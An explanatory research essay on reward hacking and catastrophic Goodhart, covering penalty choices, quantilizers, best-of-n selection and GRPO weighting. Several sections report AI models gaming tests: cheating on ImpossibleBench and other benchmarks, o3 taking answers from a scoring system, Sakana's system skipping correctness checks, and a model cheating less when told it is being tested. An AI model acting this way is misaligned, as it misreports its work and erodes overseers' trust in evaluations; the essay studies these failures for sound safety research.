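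It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true value. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model judges very good and very bad responses perfectly, but for true values between −1 and 1 it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses that the reward model has overrated. However high a score you demand, the average true value never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say that it falls back to zero, but the responses that survive are those with a true value close to 1.)

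### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked normally distributed. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify, but random text is a poor substitute for what a chatbot writes.

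Random samples rarely include the most extreme scores, so researchers also used a search method, originally designed to get around chatbots' safety training, to look for text that the larger reward model would score highly. The best text it found scored only about two points above the average, and the chatbot would almost never have written it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original chatbot, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection of good responses would raise the average reward far more at the same KL divergence.

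This is good evidence that these two reward models were not dangerous in this way, although a better search might have found higher scores. It is weaker evidence about rewards based on profits, downloads or other real-world results, which more often have heavy tails.

More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also had to create heavy tails. They note in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that widely used open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they artificially changed the scores in their main experiment.

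There is also the practical objection, raised by one reader in a discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the blog post that presented the theory, that training has to encounter an extreme reward before it can make that reward more common. Under the Pareto distribution, the highest of 100 million rewards is typically around 10,000, so a training run of that size would almost certainly not find a reward above one million by chance. And if a reward is large enough to change the model despite being so rare, developers should easily spot it as an outlier.

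The reply was that future systems might work out how to earn a reward they had never received, or learn through some internal process that people can't observe. That is possible, but it is more speculative than the danger of a chatbot getting a high score by chance, and a different problem. Training can also approach an extreme reward gradually, since making responses that earn 10,000 more common may lead the model to responses that earn 20,000. Developers would still have a chance to notice the lower-scoring responses first.

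Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that succeeded without it, including one that used simple rules to score reasoning problems. The paper describes the penalty as a last resort because it limits how far a faulty reward can lead the model but doesn't correct the reward. These successes don't contradict Kwa and colleagues, since a score that only records whether an answer is right can't have a heavy tail.

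### Changing the penalty

KL divergence fails with heavy tails because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. One alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which uses the square:

χ² = average of (π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1)²,

where the average is over the base policy's responses. In the Pareto example, making rewards above *t* more common has a χ² cost of about 100 at every threshold, instead of a cost that shrinks to zero.

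There is a simple limit on how much reward a policy can gain:

gain in average reward ≤ √(χ² × variance of the reward under the base policy).

The gain is the average, under the base policy, of each response's (π/π₀ − 1) times the difference between its reward and the average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain cannot exceed the square root of the product of these two factors' average squares. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves the same limit for rewards scaled to have a variance of 1.

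The limit is useful only if the variance is finite. If the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³, the variance is 0.75, so gaining 10 requires a χ² of at least 133. If the chance is 1/*t*², the variance is infinite and the formula gives no limit. A policy could then gain any amount while keeping χ² close to zero, by spreading extra probability over a huge range of rewards. But gaining 10 with a χ² of 0.01 would require rewards of around e⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the lack of a limit is unlikely to matter in practice.

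Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 1, the factor for a response that scores 10 is about 8,100 times the factor for one that scores 1. Under a chi-squared penalty, the factor grows linearly above some minimum reward, so a few extreme scores have much less influence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming heavy tails. They study models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons and find that the KL penalty is too weak to stop training from exploiting errors where data are scarce. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of a standard training method, and prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover well.

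For systems that act over many steps, it may be better to base the penalty on the situations they end up in. A self-driving car on a cliff road can go over the edge after a very small change in how often it turns sharply right. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply a chi-squared penalty to the states the system visits as well as its actions. They compared penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in chatbot training. In the traffic simulation, the proxy reward was average speed and the true reward was shorter journeys. Penalising changes in visited states led to higher true rewards in all four settings. Chi-squared often did better than KL and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

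Their theory assumes that the proxy and true rewards are correlated under the base policy. Liu and colleagues use the same assumption to calculate the worst that could happen. If the correlation is *r* and a policy raises the average proxy reward by *g* standard deviations, then the true reward rises by at least

*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

standard deviations. Suppose that *r* = 0.9 and *g* = 1. With a χ² of 1, the smallest possible for that gain, the true reward must rise by at least 0.9. With a χ² of 5.3, it might not rise at all, and with a χ² of 10, it might fall by 0.4. The same proxy gain is therefore much less reassuring if the policy had to change a lot to get it. Liu and colleagues trained systems to do well against the worst case and got better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five simulated environments.

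### Testing penalties on heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a setting α:

D_α = ln(Σ π(*y*)^α π₀(*y*)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. Higher values of α put more weight on the responses whose probability has risen most. In the Pareto example, raising the chance of extreme rewards produces a divergence of 4.6 at every threshold if α = 2. If α = 3, the divergence is 6.9 at a threshold of 1,000 and 10.4 at one million, so pursuing the rarest rewards is penalized most.

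A limit on Rényi divergence provably prevents unlimited gains in proxy reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as e^(−*x*^θ), for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/*x*². The result bounds only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more useful.

The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot on scores from a small reward model. It made the scores heavy-tailed by raising their size to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping the sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, so the order of the responses stays the same but the few highest scores dominate training. A stronger reward model that had no role in training then scored the chatbot.

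With a KL penalty and the altered scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the chatbot moved away from its base policy, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties for α from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

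In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from a weakness in the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by searching for sequences of tokens (fragments of text). Such a search can find nonsense that gets very high scores. The reward model received only the response and not the prompt, which probably made the attack easier. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and as they rose, the score from a separate reward model eventually fell. With α set to 2 or 4, the two scores tended to rise together and then level off.

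These results support the theory, but they probably overstate the advantage of Rényi divergence. For any given change in the model, the divergence is at least as large at a higher α. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger than the KL penalty. A larger β might have prevented some of the collapse under KL. Both experiments also used reward models as judges, and those can make mistakes too.

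Guarantees for KL regularization are also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that some training methods work with a faulty reward if the noise is light-tailed, but leaves heavy-tailed noise for future work.

### Quantilizers

Another approach is the quantilizer, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, instead of always choosing the top action. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, keeping the relative likelihoods that the base policy gave those actions.

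A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the base policy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, explains that expected harm therefore rises by at most the same factor. If one in a million of the base policy's actions would cause $100 million of damage, the expected cost is $100. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most $1,000, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most $10,000. A system that always picked the highest-scoring action might cause the full $100 million of damage every time.

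The limit works even with a 1/*t*² tail. The top 1% of rewards average 20, compared with 2 for the base policy, and the quantilizer can't do better by making one-in-a-trillion rewards ten million times as common. A quantilizer limits the largest increase in any action's probability, which is what a Rényi divergence measures as α grows without limit, so it is an extreme version of the same remedy.

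The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base policy, so if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, multiplying its expected harm by ten may be unacceptable. Harm can also build up over repeated decisions. With *q* = 0.1, each action becomes at most ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten actions could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

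*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further objections to quantilizers. Someone has to find a trustworthy base policy and decide how much risk to accept. Lowering *q* may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make the systems it builds quantilizers too.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error. The guarantee holds if the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only copying the base policy gives any guarantee.

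Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move forward without falling over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was video pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball data included only 380 recorded games, so even a quantilizer using the top tenth had just 38 to learn from.

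### Choosing the best of *n* responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-*n* selection, the chatbot writes *n* responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. Like a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, this makes any response at most *n* times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of *n*.

Even when harm is limited, the chosen response may not be good. In the next table, true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the true value plus an independent error, which is either normal with the same standard deviation or follows the 1/*x*² Pareto distribution.

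| Responses sampled | True value of the chosen one (normal error) | True value of the chosen one (Pareto error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

With normally distributed errors, more samples keep helping. With Pareto errors, the best of ten responses is a real improvement, but the best of 10,000 is hardly better than a random response, because the top-scoring response is nearly always the one with the largest error.

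Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value returns to that of the base policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no maximum, the average grows without limit. Both results assume that error and true value are independent.

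The outcome is reversed if true value has the much heavier tail. A venture fund that picks start-ups by their measured profits will mostly find successful companies if real profits vary far more than accounting errors. In the discussion of the blog post, neither side had data to settle which tail is heavier in practice. Those defending the post expected errors to have the heavier tail, because measures so often break down when people optimise them. A reader expected the two tails to be similar and thought almost any result was possible.

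More sampling can make responses worse even without heavy tails. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds four possible patterns as selection becomes more aggressive: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Because the true reward changes direction at most once, a developer who can measure true quality on some examples can search for the best *n*, the number of responses to sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests lowering the scores of responses that the reward model is uncertain about, since the model may be accurate only on typical responses.

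*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to the scores of each prompt's responses. Because these scores run from 0 to 1, the paper uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many responses to a prompt score close to 1. A light tail means that high scores are very rare. In one heavy-tailed case, 79% of responses would score above 0.9, compared with one in ten billion in a light-tailed case.

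One method picks a response at random, with each response weighted by its score. The weights can grow exponentially with the score, which corresponds to a KL penalty, or linearly, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. With a typical form of these weights, a response that scores 1 might be 148 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear rule. The method estimates the tail of the score distribution from the highest scores for each prompt, then uses a rule closer to exponential when high scores are rare and closer to linear when they are common.

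Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three chatbots and four reward models, using up to 1,024 responses per question. Plain best-of-*n* and the exponential rule improved accuracy at first, but accuracy later fell while the reward-model scores kept rising. The straight-line rule stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak accuracy than the straight-line rule and avoided the later fall. The adaptive method is less reliable with fewer than about 50 responses because its estimate of the tail is noisy.

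Despite the warning about long shots, their advice to select more aggressively when high scores are rare makes sense in their model. When nearly all scores are low, even exponential weights change the chatbot's behaviour only slightly, and with cautious weights it would hardly ever find an unusually good answer. But their scores can't exceed 1, so one freak response can never be worth a million ordinary ones. The experiments therefore don't show that the method would work with the unlimited rewards that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

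## Do AI systems cheat more when honest success is unlikely?

A coding model rewarded only for passing tests can learn to rely on a rare exploit, meaning a way to pass without doing the task. On a hard task, the exploit may be the only behaviour that earns any reward. This can happen even though heavy tails aren't a danger with this kind of reward.

Suppose a model uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, however hard the task is. If it also solves the task honestly half the time, about one pass in 500 comes from the exploit. If it solves the task honestly once in 1,000 attempts, half of the passes come from the exploit, and if it can't solve the task at all, every pass does. Training reinforces whatever behavior passes, so training on harder tasks reinforces cheating more relative to honest work. The same exploit may also work on many tasks, while an honest solution to one hard problem may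 not help much with the next.

### How much weight does a rare success get?

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a weight of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. If a fraction *p* of the attempts pass, the average reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so each pass gets a weight of

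√((1 − *p*)/*p*).

A passing attempt gets a weight of 1 if half the attempts pass and about 3.9 if only one in 16 does. If that single pass is an exploit, training reinforces it almost four times as strongly as it would reinforce each honest pass if eight of the 16 had passed.

Hard tasks still don't dominate training overall. The total weight on passes is proportional to *p* × √((1 − *p*)/*p*), or √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is greatest when half the attempts pass. The table shows this for groups of 16, and for a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

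| Passes out of 16 | Weight on each pass (GRPO) | Total weight on passes (GRPO) | Weight on each pass (Dr. GRPO) | Total weight on passes (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 6.93 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 3.87 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that the division inflates the weights on tasks where nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* across tasks, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of *p*. Under GRPO, a small improvement in the pass rate therefore counts about twice as much when the rate is one in 16 as when it is one in two, and about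 16 times as much when it is one in 1,000. The total weight in the table still peaks at eight passes because a task with few passes has few successes for training to reinforce.

Dropping the division weakens a lone exploit, but the exploit still gets nearly twice the weight of each of eight passes and is still the only behaviour in its group that training reinforces. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that including easier problems reduced reward hacking in a small coding model trained with GRPO, which is what we would expect if honest passes compete with exploits.

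### Training can't reinforce what never happens

If all 16 attempts in a group fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. An exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about one group in 600. A run of 1,000 groups has an 80% chance of including that exploit, but only a 1.6% chance of including one that turns up once in a million attempts.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that unlikely exploits have little influence even without this sampling problem. They imagine training that takes every possible response into account. Each response still affects training in proportion to its probability, so a very unlikely one gets only a tiny push and stays unlikely. Suppose one policy trains on the true rewards and another on rewards that are wrong for some set of responses. The probabilities that the two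 policies give to any outcome differ by at most ε if the set's initial probability is no more than

2ε / (Δ × e^(10*B*²*T*)).

Here Δ is the largest error in the rewards, *T* is the length of training, and *B* is the size of the largest vector that represents a response in the paper's model. With ε = 1%, *B* = 1 and rewards as wrong as their scale allows (Δ = 2), the limit is about one in 2.2 million for *T* = 1 and about one in 49 billion for *T* = 2. The guarantee therefore becomes very weak in long training runs, although an exploit above the limit may still do no harm.

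The theorem also covers only a simple model with a single prompt and without GRPO's normalisation. Real training uses many tasks, so a model might learn an exploit on a task where it is easy to find and then use it on others. Cheating is fairly common in many tests of finished models.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 4 while the altered test accepts only 5. The researchers told models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so any pass shows that the model cheated. In the "one-off" version they changed a single expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicted an existing one. Models could submit up to ten times and learned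 which tests had failed.

On the one-off version of tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the one-off version of short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. The chance of an honest pass is zero in both cases, so it can't explain why GPT-5 cheated 26 times as often on the large projects. Those tasks involved many files, and models had more tools to work with, which may have created more opportunities to cheat.

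The wording of the instructions also made a large difference on the conflicting short problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose instruction and 1% with a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. All the instructions prohibited changing the tests. On the large projects, a similar change in wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

The options a model has after failing also affect how often it cheats. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on the conflicting large projects. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by referring it to a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to depend on having no acceptable way to give up.

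### Do newer models still cheat?

Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's safety report, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when instructed not to cheat. Both rates were lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating but increased Opus 4.6's.

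Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that they could in principle solve honestly. The harshest instruction, a threat of automatic failure for cheating, cut the rate from 33% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with such a warning than without one.

| Test | Model | Cheating with a loose instruction or none | Cheating with a strict instruction |
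|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Impossible large projects (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Impossible computer tasks (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 31.6% |
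| | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Kouremetis) | 22 models | 33% | 8.5% |

Some earlier instructions against cheating hardly worked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. These rates are all multiples of 5%, so they may come from about 20 attempts each, and the rise to 95% could easily be due to chance.

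The most recent results come from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a set of tasks with planted shortcuts, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on one task where Fable 5.2 normally cheated 34% of the time, telling it that the task was part of a test of behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on a programming task with no planted shortcut, after peralice had raised the target score to make it harder to reach. These findings are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, low cheating rates in obvious tests are weaker evidence than they used to be of how a model behaves elsewhere.

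### Harder tasks with the same exploits

To test whether AI systems cheat more as honest success becomes less likely, researchers need to make tasks harder without changing the available exploits. They can't test this with impossible tasks alone, because the chance of honest success is always zero.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on easier and harder versions of tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The harder versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. Every model cheated more on the harder versions. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The average across models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%.

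Thaman attributes the increase to models cheating when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution. But the harder tasks also took more actions, such as running a command. A typical honest solution needed 12 in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. If a model had the same 0.39% chance of cheating at every action, the extra actions alone would raise its overall cheating rate from 4.6% to 8.6%, which is almost the whole increase.

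*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem. It tested five models on three single-player games at five levels of difficulty, with the same two kinds of planted exploit at each level. In most combinations of model and game, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Harder versions of the word game Wordle allowed fewer guesses, so longer play is unlikely to explain an increase in cheating there. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, which is enough to show a trend across the whole experiment but not to measure its size precisely.

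Roth and colleagues also varied the pressure on the models by telling some that they would be replaced if they lost. This barely changed how often the models cheated, though Claude and Gemini cheated less. A hard game therefore seems to encourage cheating in a way that a higher stated penalty for losing doesn't.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for the effect of difficulty by tracking a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with a task going badly. In the model Qwen, this signal rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench and on a second set of coding tasks, though the second set had only five runs with cheating. No level of the signal made cheating inevitable. Another model, Gemma, solved the second set honestly in early runs and never used the shortcut.

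Cheating may also increase with the size of a program. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse a model's program does on hidden tests than on tests the model could see. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solutions had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000 lines. *SpecBench* attributes this mainly to the growing number of parts that have to work together, not to the difficulty of any one part. A gap could also come from an honest but unfinished program, so it is a less direct sign of cheating than a pass on an impossible task.

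If low odds of success cause cheating, more capable models should cheat less on the same tasks, because they can solve more of them. *SpecBench* finds this pattern, but *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks can't be passed honestly, generally finds more cheating by more capable models. The two results are compatible because greater ability can help a model find ways to cheat on either kind of task, but it can help the model pass honestly only when the task is possible.

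### Is it the low odds or something else?

Hard tasks are often difficult to check, so they may have weaker graders. A model would then cheat more often on them even if its chance of success had no effect on its behaviour. Thaman found that protecting the files used for grading, checking each step and making similar changes cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models' success rate stayed almost the same (82.8% compared with 83.2%). Removing opportunities to cheat had at least as large an effect as making the tasks harder.

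How often models cheat also depends on the type of exploit. In Roth and colleagues' two-player games, models could cheat by reading their opponent's instructions or by changing what the opponent saw. They won about 46% of their honest games in both cases, but they read the instructions in 17.5% of runs and changed what the opponent saw in only 3.8%.

Another possibility is that models cheat when they can't tell whether they have succeeded. Thaman joined tasks into sequences and found that cheating jumped once a sequence was long enough to include a hidden check that the model couldn't run itself. This is different from success being unlikely, because a model might have a good chance of passing such a check without being able to confirm it.

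To separate these causes, researchers could first remove the exploit and measure how often each model solves each task honestly. They would then restore the exploit and give the model a useful hint in a random half of the runs. The task, grader and exploit would stay the same, so the hint would change only the odds of honest success, provided it left the number of steps roughly unchanged. Fewer steps would also mean fewer opportunities to cheat. If the hint reduced cheating most on tasks that the model could rarely solve without it, low odds of honest success would be the likely cause.

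That experiment would show how a finished model responds to poor odds, but not whether training on hard tasks taught it to cheat. To test that, researchers would have to train some copies of the same model on easier tasks and others on harder ones, with the same exploit available in both, and then compare the copies on a common test.

### Searches that keep only the best result

A search that keeps only the best result, such as best-of-*n* selection, can also select a rare exploit. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains an error or exploit that makes it outscore every honest attempt. The chance of selecting a flawed result from *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1% for ten attempts, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. This can happen even if the scores don't have a heavy tail, because a flawed result only has to beat the best honest one.

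In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It generated many versions, tested them and kept improving the fastest ones. Sakana reported that some were 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code. An outside user examined some of the kernels, and part of the results turned out to be bogus (Import AI, 2025). Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it skip the correctness check in some cases, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

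A search that builds on its best results is riskier than one that makes independent attempts. If a flawed kernel gets the top score, the search may base later versions on it. These can inherit the flaw, so one exploit can produce a series of impressive results.

In June 2025, METR reported that o3, when asked to write a fast kernel, instead submitted code that took the correct answer from the scoring system. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of runs in which three models repeatedly tried to improve kernels and other algorithms. It also scores the programs on realistic tasks that the models don't see during the search. If a program's score rises on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, the search has probably improved the score without improving the program.

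### When a score is too good

An extreme score is suspicious for the same reason as a bet won at very long odds. Suppose again that one kernel in 1,000 is flawed. The table's other figures are also invented, but they show how quickly the evidence of a flaw grows with the reported speed-up.

| Reported speed-up | Chance for an honest kernel | Chance for a flawed kernel | Probability that the kernel is flawed |
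|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 times | 1 in 10 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Over 10 times | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 83% |
| Over 100 times | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 99.95% |

In the last row, 0.1% of kernels are flawed and 20% of those report a speed-up of over 100 times, which is 1 in 5,000 of all kernels. Only about 1 in 10 million kernels is honest and reports a speed-up that large. Among kernels reporting such speed-ups, flawed ones therefore outnumber honest ones by about 2,000 to one, even though flawed kernels are rare overall.

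The conclusion depends on how rare honest successes are. If the original code was so wasteful that one honest kernel in 1,000 could run over 100 times as fast, the probability of a flaw would be only 17%. With pass-or-fail rewards, the equivalent of an extreme score is a pass on a task the model almost never solves. ImpossibleBench is the limiting case because its tasks can't be passed honestly, so every pass is evidence of cheating. As models improve, a pass on a difficult but solvable task becomes less suspicious.

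A developer who finds a remarkable result will usually check it again, but one check may not be enough. Suppose a second test accepts every valid kernel and catches 90% of flawed ones. If a kernel that seems ten times as fast passes this test, the probability that it is flawed falls from 83% to 33%. If a kernel that seems 100 times as fast passes, the probability is still 99.5%.

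## Does capping the payoff reduce tampering?

A cap is an upper limit on the payoff from one outcome or on the size of a position. A developer who distrusts extreme scores can use a cap to avoid rewarding them more. Suppose honest work on a task always scores 0.9, while an exploit scores 50 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise. Without a cap, the exploit scores 50*r* on average, so it beats honest work if it succeeds more than 1.8% of the time. If the developer counts every score above 1 as 1, the exploit averages only *r* and has to succeed more than 90% of the time to beat honest work.

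| Cap on the score | How often the exploit must succeed to beat honest work |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 1 | 90% |

Without a cap, one huge score makes up for many failures. An exploit that succeeds one time in five beats honest work under a cap of 10 but not under a cap of 2. An exploit that succeeds 95% of the time beats honest work under every cap in the table. A more capable optimizer will usually have more of these reliable exploits, so a cap that deters tampering by one model may not deter it in its successor.

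A cap makes checking much more effective, even against a reliable exploit. Suppose the developer catches some of the successful exploits and gives them a score of 0. For honest work to have a higher expected score than the 95% exploit, she has to catch 98% of the successful exploits without a cap, but only a little over 5% with a cap of 1.

The calculation assumes that honest work always succeeds. On a harder task, honest work might score 0.9 only one time in ten, for an average of 0.09. With rewards capped at 1, an exploit that succeeds more than 9% of the time would then have a higher average. A reward for passing tests already has a maximum of 1, so capping can't reduce the cheating that researchers find on very hard coding tasks.

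### Rewards that level off

A strict cap gives a chatbot no reason to improve a response that has already reached the limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a gradual version (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They replace the reward model's score *r* with

sigmoid(*r* − *r*₀) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* − *r*₀))),

where *r*₀ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, written by the chatbot as it was before this training. A response that only matches the reference gets 0.5. A response 1 point better gets 0.73, one 2.2 points better gets 0.9, and one 50 points better gets almost exactly 1. The last two are nearly the same as honest work and the capped exploit in the first example.

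Under the standard model of human comparisons, the formula gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. Fu and colleagues therefore call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR.

They give two reasons for this shape. First, very large rewards cause large errors in the critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards during some kinds of training, and these errors lead to erratic changes in the chatbot. Second, raising low scores is safer than raising high ones. In their tests, the reward model's estimated preference matched an outside judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a response scoring 1.4 points above the reference. Above that, higher scores were a weaker guide to quality. The sigmoid is steepest where training starts and almost flat where the reward model is least reliable.

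Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unaltered reward and seven other remedies on a 2-billion-parameter chatbot. Each version was trained for one pass through the data, and another language model then compared its responses with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model. The table gives win rates for the unaltered reward and five of the remedies, adjusted for length because language models tend to favour long responses when judging.

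| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| From a reward model that averages five others | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

The other three remedies also scored close to zero. These failures were severe. For example, when asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, a chatbot trained on the unaltered reward produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

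Clipping also limits the reward, but it probably did badly because its limits move with the average score. If scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, clipping keeps them between 0 and 2. Once the chatbot has learned to score 10 on average, the limits are 9 and 11, so they never stop the average from rising. When Fu and colleagues tried fixed ceilings instead, lower ones reduced reward hacking, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

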